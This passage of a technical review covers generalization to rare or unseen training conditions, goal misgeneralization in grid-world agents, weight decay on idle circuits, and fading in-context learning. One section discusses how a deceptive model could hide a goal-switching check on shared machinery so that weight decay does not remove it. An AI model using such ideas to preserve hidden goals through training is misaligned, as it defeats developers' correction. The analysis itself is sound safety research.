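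*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar division among 270 transformers that classified strings of parentheses. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, or met neither condition, so a network could classify them correctly by counting parentheses or by checking the nesting. The test strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers but were not properly nested.

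Most networks fell into clusters that followed one rule or the other, to varying degrees. A few one-layer networks followed neither rule and judged each test string by its first symbol. The architecture narrowed the options, since no one-layer network learned the nesting rule. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the seed and the training settings.

Although the choice varied between runs, the researchers could often predict it without using the test strings. In some networks, attention on familiar strings separated the positions that broke the nesting rule from those that did not. Those networks were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the test strings. But for the most common type, disabling the attention pattern made the networks follow the nesting rule more often, so the pattern was not necessarily the cause.

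The BERT results may also reflect a choice between two rules. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes Juneja and colleagues' later analysis of the same 100 models. One group of models used sentence structure, while the other relied mostly on shared words, and the two groups lay in separate low-loss regions of the weight space.

### Variation without a known rule

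A theoretical result by D'Amour and colleagues comes closer to unstructured variation. They analyzed random features models that had the same error on familiar data but different random first-layer weights. For any one model, a small shift of all the inputs can roughly triple its error while hardly changing the error of the others. The direction of the harmful shift depends on that model's random weights, so it need not correspond to anything a person would recognize.

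*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tested whether random seeds that do well on one test set also do well on another. It measured certified robustness, meaning whether one can prove that small changes to an input will not alter a network's answer. The correlation between two test sets was at least 0.966 for networks trained on handwritten digits, but as low as 0.311 for networks trained on images of frost on Mars. The digit networks therefore differed consistently, while much of the apparent advantage of a good seed on the Mars images did not carry over to the other test set. The lower correlation may partly reflect noise in the test sets, and the experiment did not test the networks under conditions excluded from training.

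Evidence that variation is unstructured is the hardest to interpret, because the variation may depend on a variable no one has identified. The maze agents' preferences looked arbitrary until Ramanauskas and Şimşek examined the color grids. Knowing which grid an agent used explained much of the variation, but chance still affected which grid it came to use.

### How rare can a condition be?

If a condition is rare in training rather than absent, the data determine the correct behavior, but training may end before the network learns it. In the linear example, the unseen offset b − w_1 should be −2, but training could not change it while x_1 was always +1. If x_1 is instead −1 in a share α of the examples, each step closes 40% × α of the remaining distance to −2, with the same step size of 0.1.

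| Share of examples with x_1 = −1 | Distance closed per step | Steps to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 3 |
| 10% | 4% | 17 |
| 1% | 0.4% | 173 |
| 0.001% | 0.0004% | about 173,000 |
| 0% | 0% | never |

When rare examples make up 1% of the training data, about 2% of the original error remains after 1,000 steps, compared with more than 99% when they make up 0.001%. Any share above zero is eventually enough in this model, though weight decay could erode what the network learns from them.

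*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured how rare such examples can be for reinforcement learning agents. The researchers built three grid worlds, each with an intended goal and a proxy goal that usually leads to the same behavior. A level is one layout of a world, and a distinguishing level is one where pursuing the proxy can reduce the agent's reward. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also trained agents on no distinguishing levels and on only distinguishing levels.

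| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese away from the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | Many keys, few chests | About 10% |

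Below these shares, ordinary training produced agents that navigated competently but pursued the proxy. The thresholds are approximate because the researchers tested only a few shares. They are also not universal, since 2% was enough in Langosco and colleagues' earlier CoinRun experiments. In Cheese on a Dish, much longer training lowered the threshold slightly.

A theorem in the paper shows why a small share of distinguishing levels may not be enough. If an agent's total reward on a level lies between 0 and 1, and distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, failing on all of them lowers the agent's average reward by at most α. With a share of 1%, an agent that always pursues the proxy can be within 0.01 of the best possible average, so a training method that stops within 0.01 of the best may return that agent. The theorem does not model which agents training favors, so it establishes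 only that this can happen.

### Amplifying a weak signal

Regret-based training gives more weight to levels with high regret, which is the best achievable reward on a level minus the reward the agent gets. If an agent always goes to the corner, its regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when the cheese is elsewhere but within reach. An adversary that selects high-regret levels will therefore choose levels with the cheese elsewhere.

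Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in an idealized case. If an agent's worst-case regret over all mixtures of levels is within ε of the lowest achievable, then its average reward on any of those mixtures is within ε of the best possible. The guarantee requires an adversary that can find the worst levels and a reward that is correct on them.

The practical methods are less powerful. Prioritized level replay draws levels from the ordinary training distribution, estimates the agent's regret on each, stores those with the highest estimates and trains on them repeatedly. If one level in 1,000 is distinguishing and the method draws 10,000 levels, it will encounter about ten. If those ten then make up half of the training, their share rises from 0.1% to 50%. In the linear example, this would cut the time needed to halve the error from about 1,700 steps to three. A second method, ACCEL,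 also makes edited copies of the stored levels.

In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training failed when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, but all the regret-based methods produced agents that pursued the cheese. When the researchers calculated each level's best achievable reward exactly, ACCEL was the most robust method and worked well in all three worlds at every positive share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to 0.001%.

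The best achievable reward on a level can rarely be calculated exactly outside such simple worlds. The alternative was to estimate it as the highest reward any agent had obtained on that level during training. In Keys and Chests, the distinguishing levels had few chests, so agents seldom obtained a high reward on them by chance. If the best achievable reward is 3 but no agent has ever obtained more than 1, an agent that averages 1 appears to have no regret. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in that world.

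Neither method can amplify a level it never encounters. If 0.001% of levels are distinguishing, 10,000 draws have about a 10% chance of including at least one. If none are, the chance is zero however many levels the method draws. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly has zero regret on all the other levels, so ranking them by regret cannot separate it from an agent that pursues the intended goal.

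In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could do this, such as moving the cheese away from the corner, ACCEL could prevent the failure even with no distinguishing levels in the original training distribution. For this to work, a developer must choose edits that can produce the condition missing from training, and the reward must still favor the intended goal under that condition.

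## Does weight decay erase unused branches?

An earlier training stage may leave a network with a conditional branch whose condition no longer occurs in training. Weights used only by that branch don't affect the loss on current training data, so they receive no gradient, but weight decay still shrinks them. Whether this removes the branch depends mostly on how long training continues and how much of the branch other behavior also relies on.

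### Penalizing machinery that training never tests

Adam Jermyn's post *Training Trace Priors* proposes penalizing models for parts that are never used in training, to guard against deception. A deceptive model would pursue the developer's goal during training and a different goal once it detected that training was over. The parts that switch goals would stay inactive during training, because activating them would raise the loss.

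The proposal concerns Boolean circuits, which consist of gates that each output 0 or 1. A training trace prior favors some circuits over others according to what their gates do on the training examples. The simplest version, the one-gate trace prior, considers each gate separately. If gate i outputs the value j on a share p_i(j) of the examples, *Training Trace Priors* makes the probability of a circuit proportional to

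exp(−sum over gates and outputs of p_i(j) ln p_i(j))

A gate that outputs 0 and 1 equally often multiplies this score by 2, while a gate with a constant output multiplies it by 1. A gate that outputs 1 on one example in a thousand multiplies it by only 1.008, so under this prior it counts almost the same as a constant gate. Since adding balanced gates always raises the score, the formula alone does not define a probability distribution. Jermyn uses it as a regularizer on top of another prior, such as one that favors small circuits.

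This version would also penalize useful parts. If the training data contains far more cats than dogs, a classifier's separate circuit for dogs is rarely active, so the prior penalizes it. Jermyn's revised formula replaces each term with −p_i(j)^m, with a large m. With m = 20, a constant gate multiplies the score by 0.37, a gate that is on for 10% of examples by 0.89, and a balanced gate by almost exactly 1. The aim is to accept any gate that has produced each output at least q times in N examples. That requires m to be at least about N/q, much larger than the logarithmic value suggested in the post.

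One commenter described a network that randomly picks one of two mirrored halves on each input, so that every neuron is active exactly half the time whatever the network computes. Jermyn answered that this doubles the circuit's size, which a complexity prior would penalize, but expected smaller versions to exist. The same commenter argued that a randomly initialized neural network already violates the prior, so training would have to overcome the penalty before it could learn anything, and by then the penalty would no longer discourage deception. Jermyn agreed that a sensible prior over circuits can become a bad regularizer for neural networks.

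Another commenter questioned whether new behavior requires a branch that went unused in training. If it doesn't, there is no unused branch for weight decay to remove. A model trained on sums like 1 + 3 and 2 + 5 might answer 10 + 2 with the same algorithm. Deceptive behavior could also come from a well-used algorithm given a new input. The maze agents that headed for the corner instead of the cheese may be an example, since the same goal guided them during and after training.

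### "Use it or lose it"

One commenter suggested that ordinary weight decay might already solve part of the problem, and called the idea "use it or lose it". A circuit needs weights well away from zero to influence the output. If those weights do not help lower the loss, no gradient opposes their decay, and they shrink until the circuit stops working.

Jermyn replied that a branch could escape weight decay by using weights that the task also needs. For example, the check for whether training is over might run in a different part of the network on each input. Each part would then do useful work some of the time, even though the check never came out true. The commenter objected that choosing the location would require weights that decay would also penalize, and asked what would push training toward such an arrangement.

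In answer, Jermyn described a network that works as an interpreter. It consists of repeated units, each of which executes one line of a program in a language the network has developed. This could be useful for ordinary tasks, so training might favor it without any hidden goal. If the program contains a loop, the number of passes can depend on the input, so the line that performs the check might run in the 20th unit on one input and in the 26th on another. Because every unit also executes lines needed for the task, the gradient maintains all the units.

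The example is a thought experiment, but it shows that a check can run on machinery the task uses. Sharing machinery in this way protects the interpreter from weight decay better than it protects the program, because the network must also store the instructions that apply only after training. If these instructions have weights of their own, those weights are idle during training and decay. They are protected only to the extent that the task uses them too. For instance, the hidden behavior might call a routine that the task already needs, so that only the link to that routine is new.

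### How much of an idle weight survives

The speed of decay follows from AdamW's full update rule:

new weight = (1 − learning rate × decay) × old weight − learning rate × scaled gradient

The scaled gradient is a running average of the weight's recent gradients divided by their typical size. For an idle weight it is zero, apart from a remnant of earlier gradients that fades within about fifty steps at common settings. Each step then simply multiplies the weight by a number slightly below 1. Since 1 − x is almost equal to exp(−x) when x is small, the fraction of the weight that remains after many steps is

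exp(−sum over steps of learning rate × decay)

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, describe the same process as a moving average, in which each weight trained with AdamW is an average of its recent updates over a timescale of 1/(learning rate × decay) steps. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, calculate how much the initial weights still contribute at the end of training, and find that using the average learning rate gives a good approximation even if the rate changes during training.

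Suppose pretraining runs for 100,000 steps at an average learning rate of 0.00015 with a weight decay of 0.1. Multiplying these three numbers gives 1.5, so an idle weight keeps e^-1.5, or about 22%, of its value. A branch usually needs several weights in series, for example one to detect the condition, one to pass on the signal and one to change the output. Its effect is proportional to the product of these weights, so if all three are idle, the branch keeps about 1% of its effect.

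If the branch originally raised a token's score by 10, it multiplied the token's odds by about 22,000. With 22% of that increase left, it multiplies the odds by about 9, and with 1% left, by only 1.12.

Sharing weights that the task maintains greatly slows a branch's erasure, but a single idle weight is enough for it to continue. By the same formula, if a branch runs through ten idle weights in series and each keeps 22% of its value, the branch keeps 0.00003% of its effect. If the task maintains nine of the ten, the branch keeps 22%.

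Fine-tuning shrinks unused weights much less. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, an unused weight keeps 99.9% of its value after 1,000 steps, and a branch that multiplies three such weights in series keeps 99.7% of its strength. Halving a single weight would take about 690,000 steps.

### Values from recent training runs

Recent training reports allow a check on these figures. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open language models with up to 375 billion parameters. The largest trained for 450,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.073. After a short warmup, its learning rate stayed at a peak of 0.00014. A shorter stage, called mid-training, then used more carefully selected data and falling learning rates.

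*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a peak learning rate of 0.0002 and a weight decay of 0.1 for its larger model. That model trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million, which implies about 350,000 steps. Most of its weight matrices use a different optimizer, Muon, but with the same decay and a matching learning rate, so the formula still gives a reasonable estimate.

| Training stage | Sum of learning rate × decay | Left of one idle weight | Left of a branch through three |
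|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining example above | 1.5 | 22% | 1% |
| K2-Horizon 375B, pretraining | 4.6 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| K2-Horizon 32B, pretraining | 9.9 | 0.005% | practically nothing |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pretraining | about 7 | 0.1% | practically nothing |
| K2-Horizon 375B, mid-training | 0.21 | 81% | 54% |
| K2-Horizon 32B, mid-training | 0.31 | 73% | 40% |
| Fine-tuning example above | 0.001 | 99.9% | 99.7% |

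The 22% in the worked example is therefore high for a current pretraining run. Over a full run, weight decay removes nearly all of any weight that stays idle from the start. How much of a branch survives depends on how much training remains after it goes idle. In the 375-billion-parameter model, a weight that went idle halfway through pretraining would keep 10% of its value, and one that was idle for only the last tenth would keep 63%. If fine-tuning creates a branch, only later fine-tuning can erode it, and at typical settings it erodes it very little.

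Decay also tends to be stronger in models that train on more data relative to their size. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) measured which AdamW timescale gives the lowest loss. The best timescale fell from about the whole run, at one training token per parameter, to about 1% of the run at 1,000 tokens per parameter. That drop contradicts Wang and Aitchison's earlier advice to hold the timescale constant as the dataset grows, though Wang and Aitchison had studied training with repeated passes over the data. *Power Lines* defines the timescale at the peak learning rate, and its schedule averages half that rate, so a weight that stays idle throughout would keep about 61% of its value at one token per parameter and practically none at 1,000.

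### Adam with an L2 penalty

A developer can also add an L2 penalty, a multiple of the sum of squared weights, to the loss. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) explains that this penalty is equivalent to weight decay under plain stochastic gradient descent but not under Adam, the optimizer AdamW is based on. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), which introduced AdamW, traces the difference to the scaling step, where Adam scales the gradient of the penalty along with the gradient of the loss. AdamW scales only the gradient of the loss and shrinks all weights by the same fraction.

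Adam with an L2 penalty shrinks an idle weight much faster than AdamW does. The penalty supplies the weight's only gradient, equal to the decay coefficient times the weight. Adam divides this gradient by its own typical size, which gives a number close to 1 or −1, so the weight moves toward zero by about one full learning rate per step, almost regardless of the decay coefficient. At a learning rate of 0.00015, an idle weight of 0.02 comes close to zero in roughly 130 steps, while under AdamW it would still have 99.8% of its value. Even at the fine-tuning rate of 0.00001, Adam with an L2 penalty would need only about 2,000 steps.

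The penalty is weaker on weights that the task uses. If the gradients of the loss on a weight are typically 0.01 and the penalty adds 0.002, the penalty moves the weight by about a fifth of the learning rate per step. The penalty is also weaker at first on a weight that has just become idle, because the weight's earlier gradients stay in Adam's running average and, at a common setting, take thousands of steps to fade.

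*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that, as expected, training a 30-million-parameter language model with Adam and an L2 penalty left more of its feed-forward units nearly unused (24%) than training with AdamW (0.9%). According to the paper, a neuron stops contributing when the gradient supporting it is small relative to the decay. These units fell out of use because they contributed little on ordinary data, so the result does not directly measure what happens to a branch whose condition never appears in training. But it suggests that the idea that networks lose what they don't use fits Adam with an L2 penalty much better than AdamW, the more common choice for large models.

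### Gates that never quite close

The arithmetic assumes that an idle weight's gradient is exactly zero. This holds for a ReLU unit that stays off on every training example. Sigmoid and softmax gates never close completely, so a branch behind such a gate still affects the training loss slightly.

The last layer of a language model has such a gate for every token. Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a nonzero probability, so the output weights of a token that never occurs in the training text still receive a gradient that lowers its score. Its input weights receive no gradient, because the model never reads the token.

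Adam and AdamW can turn a tiny gradient into a full-sized update because they divide it by its typical size. They also add a small constant, epsilon, to the denominator, which shrinks the update when the gradient is much smaller than epsilon. With epsilon at 10⁻⁸, a common value, a steady gradient of 10⁻¹² moves a weight by only 0.0001 times the learning rate per step. *DeepSeek-V4* sets epsilon to 10⁻²⁰ for the weights it trains with AdamW, including the input and output weights for tokens, so the same gradient would move one of those weights by nearly the full learning rate per step. A leak too small to affect the model's performance could therefore still determine what happens to the branch.

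If the leaked gradients have no consistent direction, AdamW pushes the weight randomly up and down. The weight's original value still decays at the rate in the table, but noise replaces it, so the weight does not settle at zero. If the pushes are independent and each about one learning rate in size, the noise reaches a typical size of √(learning rate/(2 × weight decay)). With a learning rate of 0.00015 and a weight decay of 0.1, that is 0.027, about the size of an ordinary weight.

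Decay can also open a gate that was suppressing a branch. Suppose a sigmoid gate receives −10 on ordinary inputs, so it lets through 0.005% of the branch's signal. If decay reduces the −10 to 22% of its size, the gate receives −2.2 and lets through almost 10%. The signal has also shrunk to 22%, but its effect on ordinary inputs is still nearly 500 times as large as before. Well before that point, the branch would start to cause errors, and the gradient would act on it again. The gradient might remove the signal or hold the gate shut. In the second case, it would keep decay from removing the gate's weights.

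### What normalization changes

Normalization layers can cancel some of the effect of decay. If the branch supplies the whole input to such a layer, shrinking the branch's weights does not change the layer's output, because the layer scales the signal back up. The layer stops fully compensating when the signal becomes so weak that the small constant in the normalization formula dominates.

In a transformer, the branch usually adds its signal to other signals that the task maintains. Suppose the branch contributes 2 under its condition and the rest of the network contributes 1 at right angles to it. After normalization, the branch's part is 2/√5, or 0.89. If weight decay reduces the 2 to 0.45, the normalized part is 0.41. The raw signal has fallen to 22% of its original size, but the normalized part is still 46% of what it was. Once the branch is much weaker than the other signals, its effect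 falls in proportion to its raw signal.

Developers don't always apply the same weight decay to every layer. Wang and Aitchison applied none to the weights of normalization layers, so decay would not erase any part of a branch stored there. For layers whose outputs pass through normalization, *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* recommends a decay coefficient that falls along with the learning rate. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, this produces a third less total decay than keeping the coefficient at its starting value. An idle weight that would have kept 22% of its original value then keeps 37%.

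### Unused directions in weights that are in use

A network can use a weight without using everything stored in it. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) treats a weight matrix as a sum of contributions from past training examples. Under stochastic gradient descent with weight decay, every contribution shrinks by the same factor at each step, and only new examples can restore it.

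Weight decay makes the harmful behavior more general in the toy model of feature reuse, where the weights (1, 0) produced harmful advice on the medical question but not on the financial one. The medical question has the representation (1, 2). The weights are the sum of (0.2, 0.4), which points in that direction, and (0.8, −0.4), which has no effect on the medical score. Training on the medical question maintains the first part, while decay removes the second, which had kept the harmful advice from extending to the financial question. As the weights approach (0.2, 0.4), the financial score rises from 0 to 0.8.

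### Rare conditions and the retention law

In trillions of tokens of text, many conditions are rare rather than absent. Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, derive how much of a pattern survives when occasional examples reinforce it and decay steadily weakens it. In their simplest model, each pattern has a single strength, w, and a target strength, θ. At each step the pattern appears with probability p. If it appears, the strength moves toward the target by a fraction η of the remaining distance. Forgetting then multiplies the strength by 1 − d:

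new w = (1 − d) × [w + η(θ − w)] if the pattern appears

new w = (1 − d) × w if it does not

On average, the update is (1 − d) × [w + ηp(θ − w)]. The average strength stops changing when reinforcement and forgetting balance, which happens at

w = θ × (1 − d)ηp / (d + (1 − d)ηp)

For small d, this is very nearly ηp/(d + ηp) of the target, so a pattern keeps half its strength when ηp equals d. If η is 0.01 and d is 0.00001, that happens when the pattern appears once per 1,000 examples. The forgetting rate matches AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, but η is the fraction of the remaining distance to the target that one example closes, which is different from AdamW's learning rate.

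The balance can take a long time to reach. The last column of the table assumes that the pattern starts at full strength, like a branch that an earlier training stage created.

| Share of examples with the pattern | Strength in the long run | Strength after 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 57% |
| 0.01% | 9% | 39% |
| 0.001% | 1% | 37% |
| 0% | 0% | 37% |

A pattern seen once in 100,000 examples ends up with about 1% of its strength, hardly more than one that never appears, but both still have 37% after 100,000 steps. The examples in this model support the pattern. Examples that contradicted it, such as those where the rare condition occurs and the branch gives the wrong answer, would speed up its removal.

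Gao and colleagues extend the law to a linear model in which patterns share weights. In this model, the support for a direction in representation space replaces the frequency p. Support is the average squared size of the training inputs along that direction. A pattern that never appears in training can survive if it lies along a direction that common patterns support. This is a mathematical version of Jermyn's reply that the task can maintain the machinery a hidden check uses.

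### Where real networks depart from the law

The law assumes that a pattern appears at random times with a fixed probability, that every appearance moves the weights the same fraction of the way toward the same target, and that the forgetting rate never changes. Real training breaks all three assumptions. Developers change the data mixture and the learning rate between stages, and different examples of a pattern can pull shared weights in different directions.

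AdamW also responds differently to rare gradients, so rare examples can count for much more than the law implies. If a weight receives a single gradient after a long idle period, AdamW with the averaging settings in *K2-Horizon* moves it by a total of about 5.8 times the learning rate over the following steps. The size of the gradient doesn't matter as long as it is well above epsilon. At a weight decay of 0.1, one such gradient every 2,900 steps would maintain a weight of 0.02, provided the gradients all push in the same direction.

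Gao and colleagues tested the law on a small nonlinear network trained with AdamW. The network learned to match 512 identifiers with eight labels, and some identifiers appeared much more often than others. Decay was strong, at up to 2.1% per step, but the runs lasted only 600 steps. At 1.2% per step, the decay added up to 7.2 over the run, which is comparable to the total in a large pretraining run.

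The law correctly predicted the direction of the effects in the network but not their size. At 1.2% decay, the network retained 1.3% of a group of rare associations. An association counted as retained if the network gave the correct label a probability of at least one half. When the researchers sampled that group about 3.4 times as often, the network retained 82%. Under the law, doubling the forgetting rate should double the frequency a pattern needs to survive, but in the network the required frequency rose about eightfold. The ratio of reinforcement to forgetting, which fully determines the outcome in the simple model, predicted the network's answers less accurately than the decay rate alone did.

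The order of the examples also made a large difference. Gao and colleagues trained networks on the same examples but moved extra repetitions of some associations to the beginning or the end. Without decay, the placement barely affected the final probabilities. At 1.2% decay per step, the networks retained 23% of the repeated associations when the repetitions came first and 99.5% when they came last. The late repetitions also displaced other knowledge. The networks retained 46.5% of the remaining associations with early repetitions and none with late ones.

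## What experiments show about unused and displaced circuits

The decay calculations apply to idle circuits, parts of a network that no current training data activates. Most experiments on fading circuits instead concern redundant circuits, which are active on the training data but do something another circuit can also do. For example, a language model might answer questions about a contract by reading the copy in its prompt or by recalling a memorized copy. If every prompt includes the contract and its text never changes, both methods give the right answers.

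An idle circuit receives no gradient, so only weight decay and changes to components it shares with other circuits can alter it. A redundant circuit receives a gradient as long as strengthening it would lower the loss, but loses that gradient once another circuit has removed most of the loss. Experiments on redundant circuits therefore show which of two working solutions training favors, but they don't measure how long an idle circuit survives.

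### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning means using information in a model's prompt without changing its weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to classify images of handwritten characters. Each training sequence contained eight labeled images followed by one to classify. Three of the eight showed the same character as the last image, so the model could use in-context learning to copy their label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead memorize the labels.

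Both strategies fit all the training data, so the researchers used two kinds of test sequence to tell them apart. In the first, they relabeled two familiar characters as 0 and 1 at random for each sequence, so memorized labels didn't help and guessing would be right half the time. In the second, they kept the trained labels but removed the character being tested from the context, so the network had no label to copy.

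Accuracy on the relabeled sequences rose early in training and then gradually declined, while the training loss kept falling and accuracy on the training sequences was 100%. An earlier study with the same setup had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, whereas most of these runs lasted 50 million steps. Long after the network had fitted the training data, it was still moving from one solution that fit the data toward another, so its behavior under the unseen condition depended on when training stopped.

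The decline appeared at every depth the researchers tested, and also when they replaced the images with token embeddings from language models. Using more characters or a wider network slowed the decline. They ran only two seeds per setting and did not test large language models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reproduced the rise and decline with four seeds. Models that gained layers during training and models that applied the same layers repeatedly both kept more in-context learning than an ordinary 12-layer model.

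### Does regularization prevent the decline or cause it?

When Singh and colleagues added an L2 penalty in 2023, the decline in copying slowed, and moderate penalties prevented it over the training lengths they tested. Sometimes memorization faded instead. They concluded that copying needs smaller weights than memorizing. With penalties above 0.0001, copying declined again even though memorization never developed, so the penalty was probably too strong for either strategy.

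Nguyen and Reddy (2024) appear to report the opposite in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*. They trained a transformer with one attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a fully connected network. In-context learning faded only if they regularized the attention layer more heavily than the MLP.

Their minimal model shows why. The score for the correct label is the sum of φ, which comes from the MLP's memory of the item, and w, which comes from copying. Once the network has learned to copy, the loss is approximately

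c × e^(−w) + λw²/2

Here λ is the strength of the penalty on w, and c is the average of e^(−φ) over the training items. If the MLP has memorized nothing, c is 1, and it approaches zero as memorization improves. The loss is lowest where we^w = c/λ. With λ = 0.001, this gives:

| c, the loss that memorization leaves | Copying strength w | Factor by which copying multiplies the odds of the correct label |
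|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 190 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 1.8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 1.1 |

Copying also slows memorization, because it leaves little loss for the MLP to reduce. The MLP still improves, and eventually copying lowers the loss so little that the penalty outweighs the gradient strengthening it. By the last row, the copying circuit is still active on every sequence but gets almost no gradient from the loss. A redundant circuit can therefore lose nearly all of its gradient, after which the decay calculations predict well how it shrinks. Without the penalty, w would keep growing and copying would never fade.

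The two papers' findings are more consistent than their headlines suggest, because in both, regularization discourages the circuit it is applied to. In the 2023 experiments, weight decay on the MLP layers or the image encoder reduced the decline, but weight decay on the attention layers alone did not prevent it. When regularization covers the whole network, the outcome depends on which strategy needs larger weights.

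The results still differ for training without regularization, where the 2023 networks lost in-context learning and the minimal model keeps it. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that a global penalty affects separate circuits in ways that are hard to disentangle in larger models, but this cannot explain a decline without any penalty. Their model also assumes that the two circuits are independent. If the circuits share parts, strengthening one can weaken the other even without a penalty.

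### Displaced circuits that share parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that the two strategies share parts. They studied two-layer, attention-only transformers on sequences with two labeled images and a third to classify.

The strategy that replaced copying was a hybrid in which the model recalled the character's label, then looked for that label in the context, whichever image it accompanied. Swapping the two labels in the context distinguished the strategies, because a model that copies gives the swapped label and a model that uses the hybrid gives the original one. The networks mostly copied early in training and used the hybrid by the end. They did barely better than chance when the correct label was missing from the context, so they had not simply memorized the labels.

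Both strategies use the same second-layer attention heads, which carry a label from the context to the output. The change happens in the first layer. At first, its heads link each label to the image before it, which lets the second layer find the label next to a matching image. Later, they attend to their own position instead, and the second layer finds the label by its identity. When the researchers put the final second layer into versions of the network from any point after the initial learning phase, behavior barely changed. When they froze the first layer at one stage of training, the network kept that stage's strategy.

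Sharing also helps copying emerge. On data that only copying could solve, networks learned very slowly from scratch but quickly when given the final second layer from the ordinary run. The researchers then tried second layers from a network trained only on data that required the hybrid. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences helped, but later ones did not, probably because they had become too specialized. A shared layer can therefore preserve part of a displaced circuit, but further training can make the layer unusable for the old strategy.

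A toy model in the paper reproduces the rise and fall of copying without weight decay. In a version with single numbers, where a belongs to copying, d to the hybrid, and b and c to both, the loss is

[(1 − abc)² + μ] × (1 − dbc)² + αa²d²

The last term penalizes the network for using both strategies at once, and μ gives copying a slight disadvantage. Suppose μ = α = 0.1 and b = c = 1. Pure copying (a = 1, d = 0) has a loss of 0.1, and the pure hybrid (a = 0, d = 1) has a loss of zero. In the full model, d has 160 entries and a has 20, so the network learns copying first and then abandons it. If μ is zero, both pure strategies have zero loss, and the network keeps the one it learns faster.

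This suggested a way to make in-context learning last. In the original data, copying requires the model to match two different drawings of a character, and the match is imperfect. When the researchers used the same drawing in the context and as the image to classify, in-context learning persisted in the small transformers and showed no sign of declining in the larger 12-layer setup from 2023, so a difference in loss too small to affect training accuracy had determined which strategy lasted.

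### Decline without competing circuits

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same decline in networks that never form the attention heads usually responsible for copying. It explains the decline as the result of a trade-off between a solution's loss and its complexity.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) finds the decline even in kernel machines, which can't form circuits because their features stay fixed. The task is to infer a linear rule from noisy examples in the context, and all the training contexts come from a limited set of rules. A generalizing solution fits a new rule to each context, while a memorizing solution chooses among the training rules.

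As the number of training examples grows, the kernel machine learns the memorizing solution's lowest-degree terms first. The terms up to degree three approximate the generalizing solution, and the higher-degree terms then pull predictions toward the nearest training rule. In one example with 16 training rules, the error on new rules fell and then rose, while the error on the training rules only fell. Experiments matched the theory up to 50,000 examples, and the researchers extended its predictions to a trillion. This resembles the first view's preference for low degree, except that the higher-degree terms come in with more data rather than more passes over the same data.

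In this account, later terms add to the earlier ones and nothing fades, so a behavior's disappearance under an unseen condition doesn't by itself show that a circuit has decayed. Turnbull and Simon also substantially delayed memorization in transformers by removing higher-order statistical patterns from the set of training rules while keeping the number of rules the same.

### What a circuit costs

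Weight decay can also favor generalization over memorization. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones, then begins to generalize after much more training. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the size of the weights each circuit needs. A circuit is efficient if it produces a large output from a small parameter norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorizes first. Further training can then lower the total loss by strengthening the generalizing circuit and weakening the memorizing one.

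Unlike a generalizing circuit, a memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the dataset grows, because it has more to store. The two are equally efficient at some critical dataset size.

For instance, suppose that to produce one unit of output, the generalizing circuit needs a squared norm of 4 and the memorizing circuit needs 1 for every 500 examples. The two needs are equal at 2,000 examples. If each circuit's output is proportional to its weights, the combination with the smallest total squared norm divides the output in inverse proportion to these needs. The generalizing circuit then supplies 80% of the output at 8,000 examples and 33% at 1,000. On new inputs the circuits give different answers and the network outputs the stronger circuit's answer, so accuracy drops sharply as the number of examples falls below about 2,000. If the output is proportional to the square of the weights, as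 in a circuit with two layers in series, the circuit that needs the smaller squared norm supplies all of the output.

Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers that added numbers modulo 113, a task with 12,769 possible input pairs. To isolate memorization, they trained networks on random labels. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same output, while networks that had learned the general rule did not.

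The theory also predicted "ungrokking". The researchers trained a network on the full dataset until it generalized perfectly, then continued training it on a subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the test sums fell close to zero. The final accuracy was almost the same at every strength of weight decay they tried. The theory predicts this because the strength does not change which circuit is more efficient. They found similar transitions on other tasks.

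Removing examples from the dataset was enough to make the network give wrong answers on the missing ones, even though the general circuit was still correct on every example that remained. This is the closest these experiments come to a condition disappearing from training, but the displaced circuit was redundant, and a competing circuit had taken over its function.

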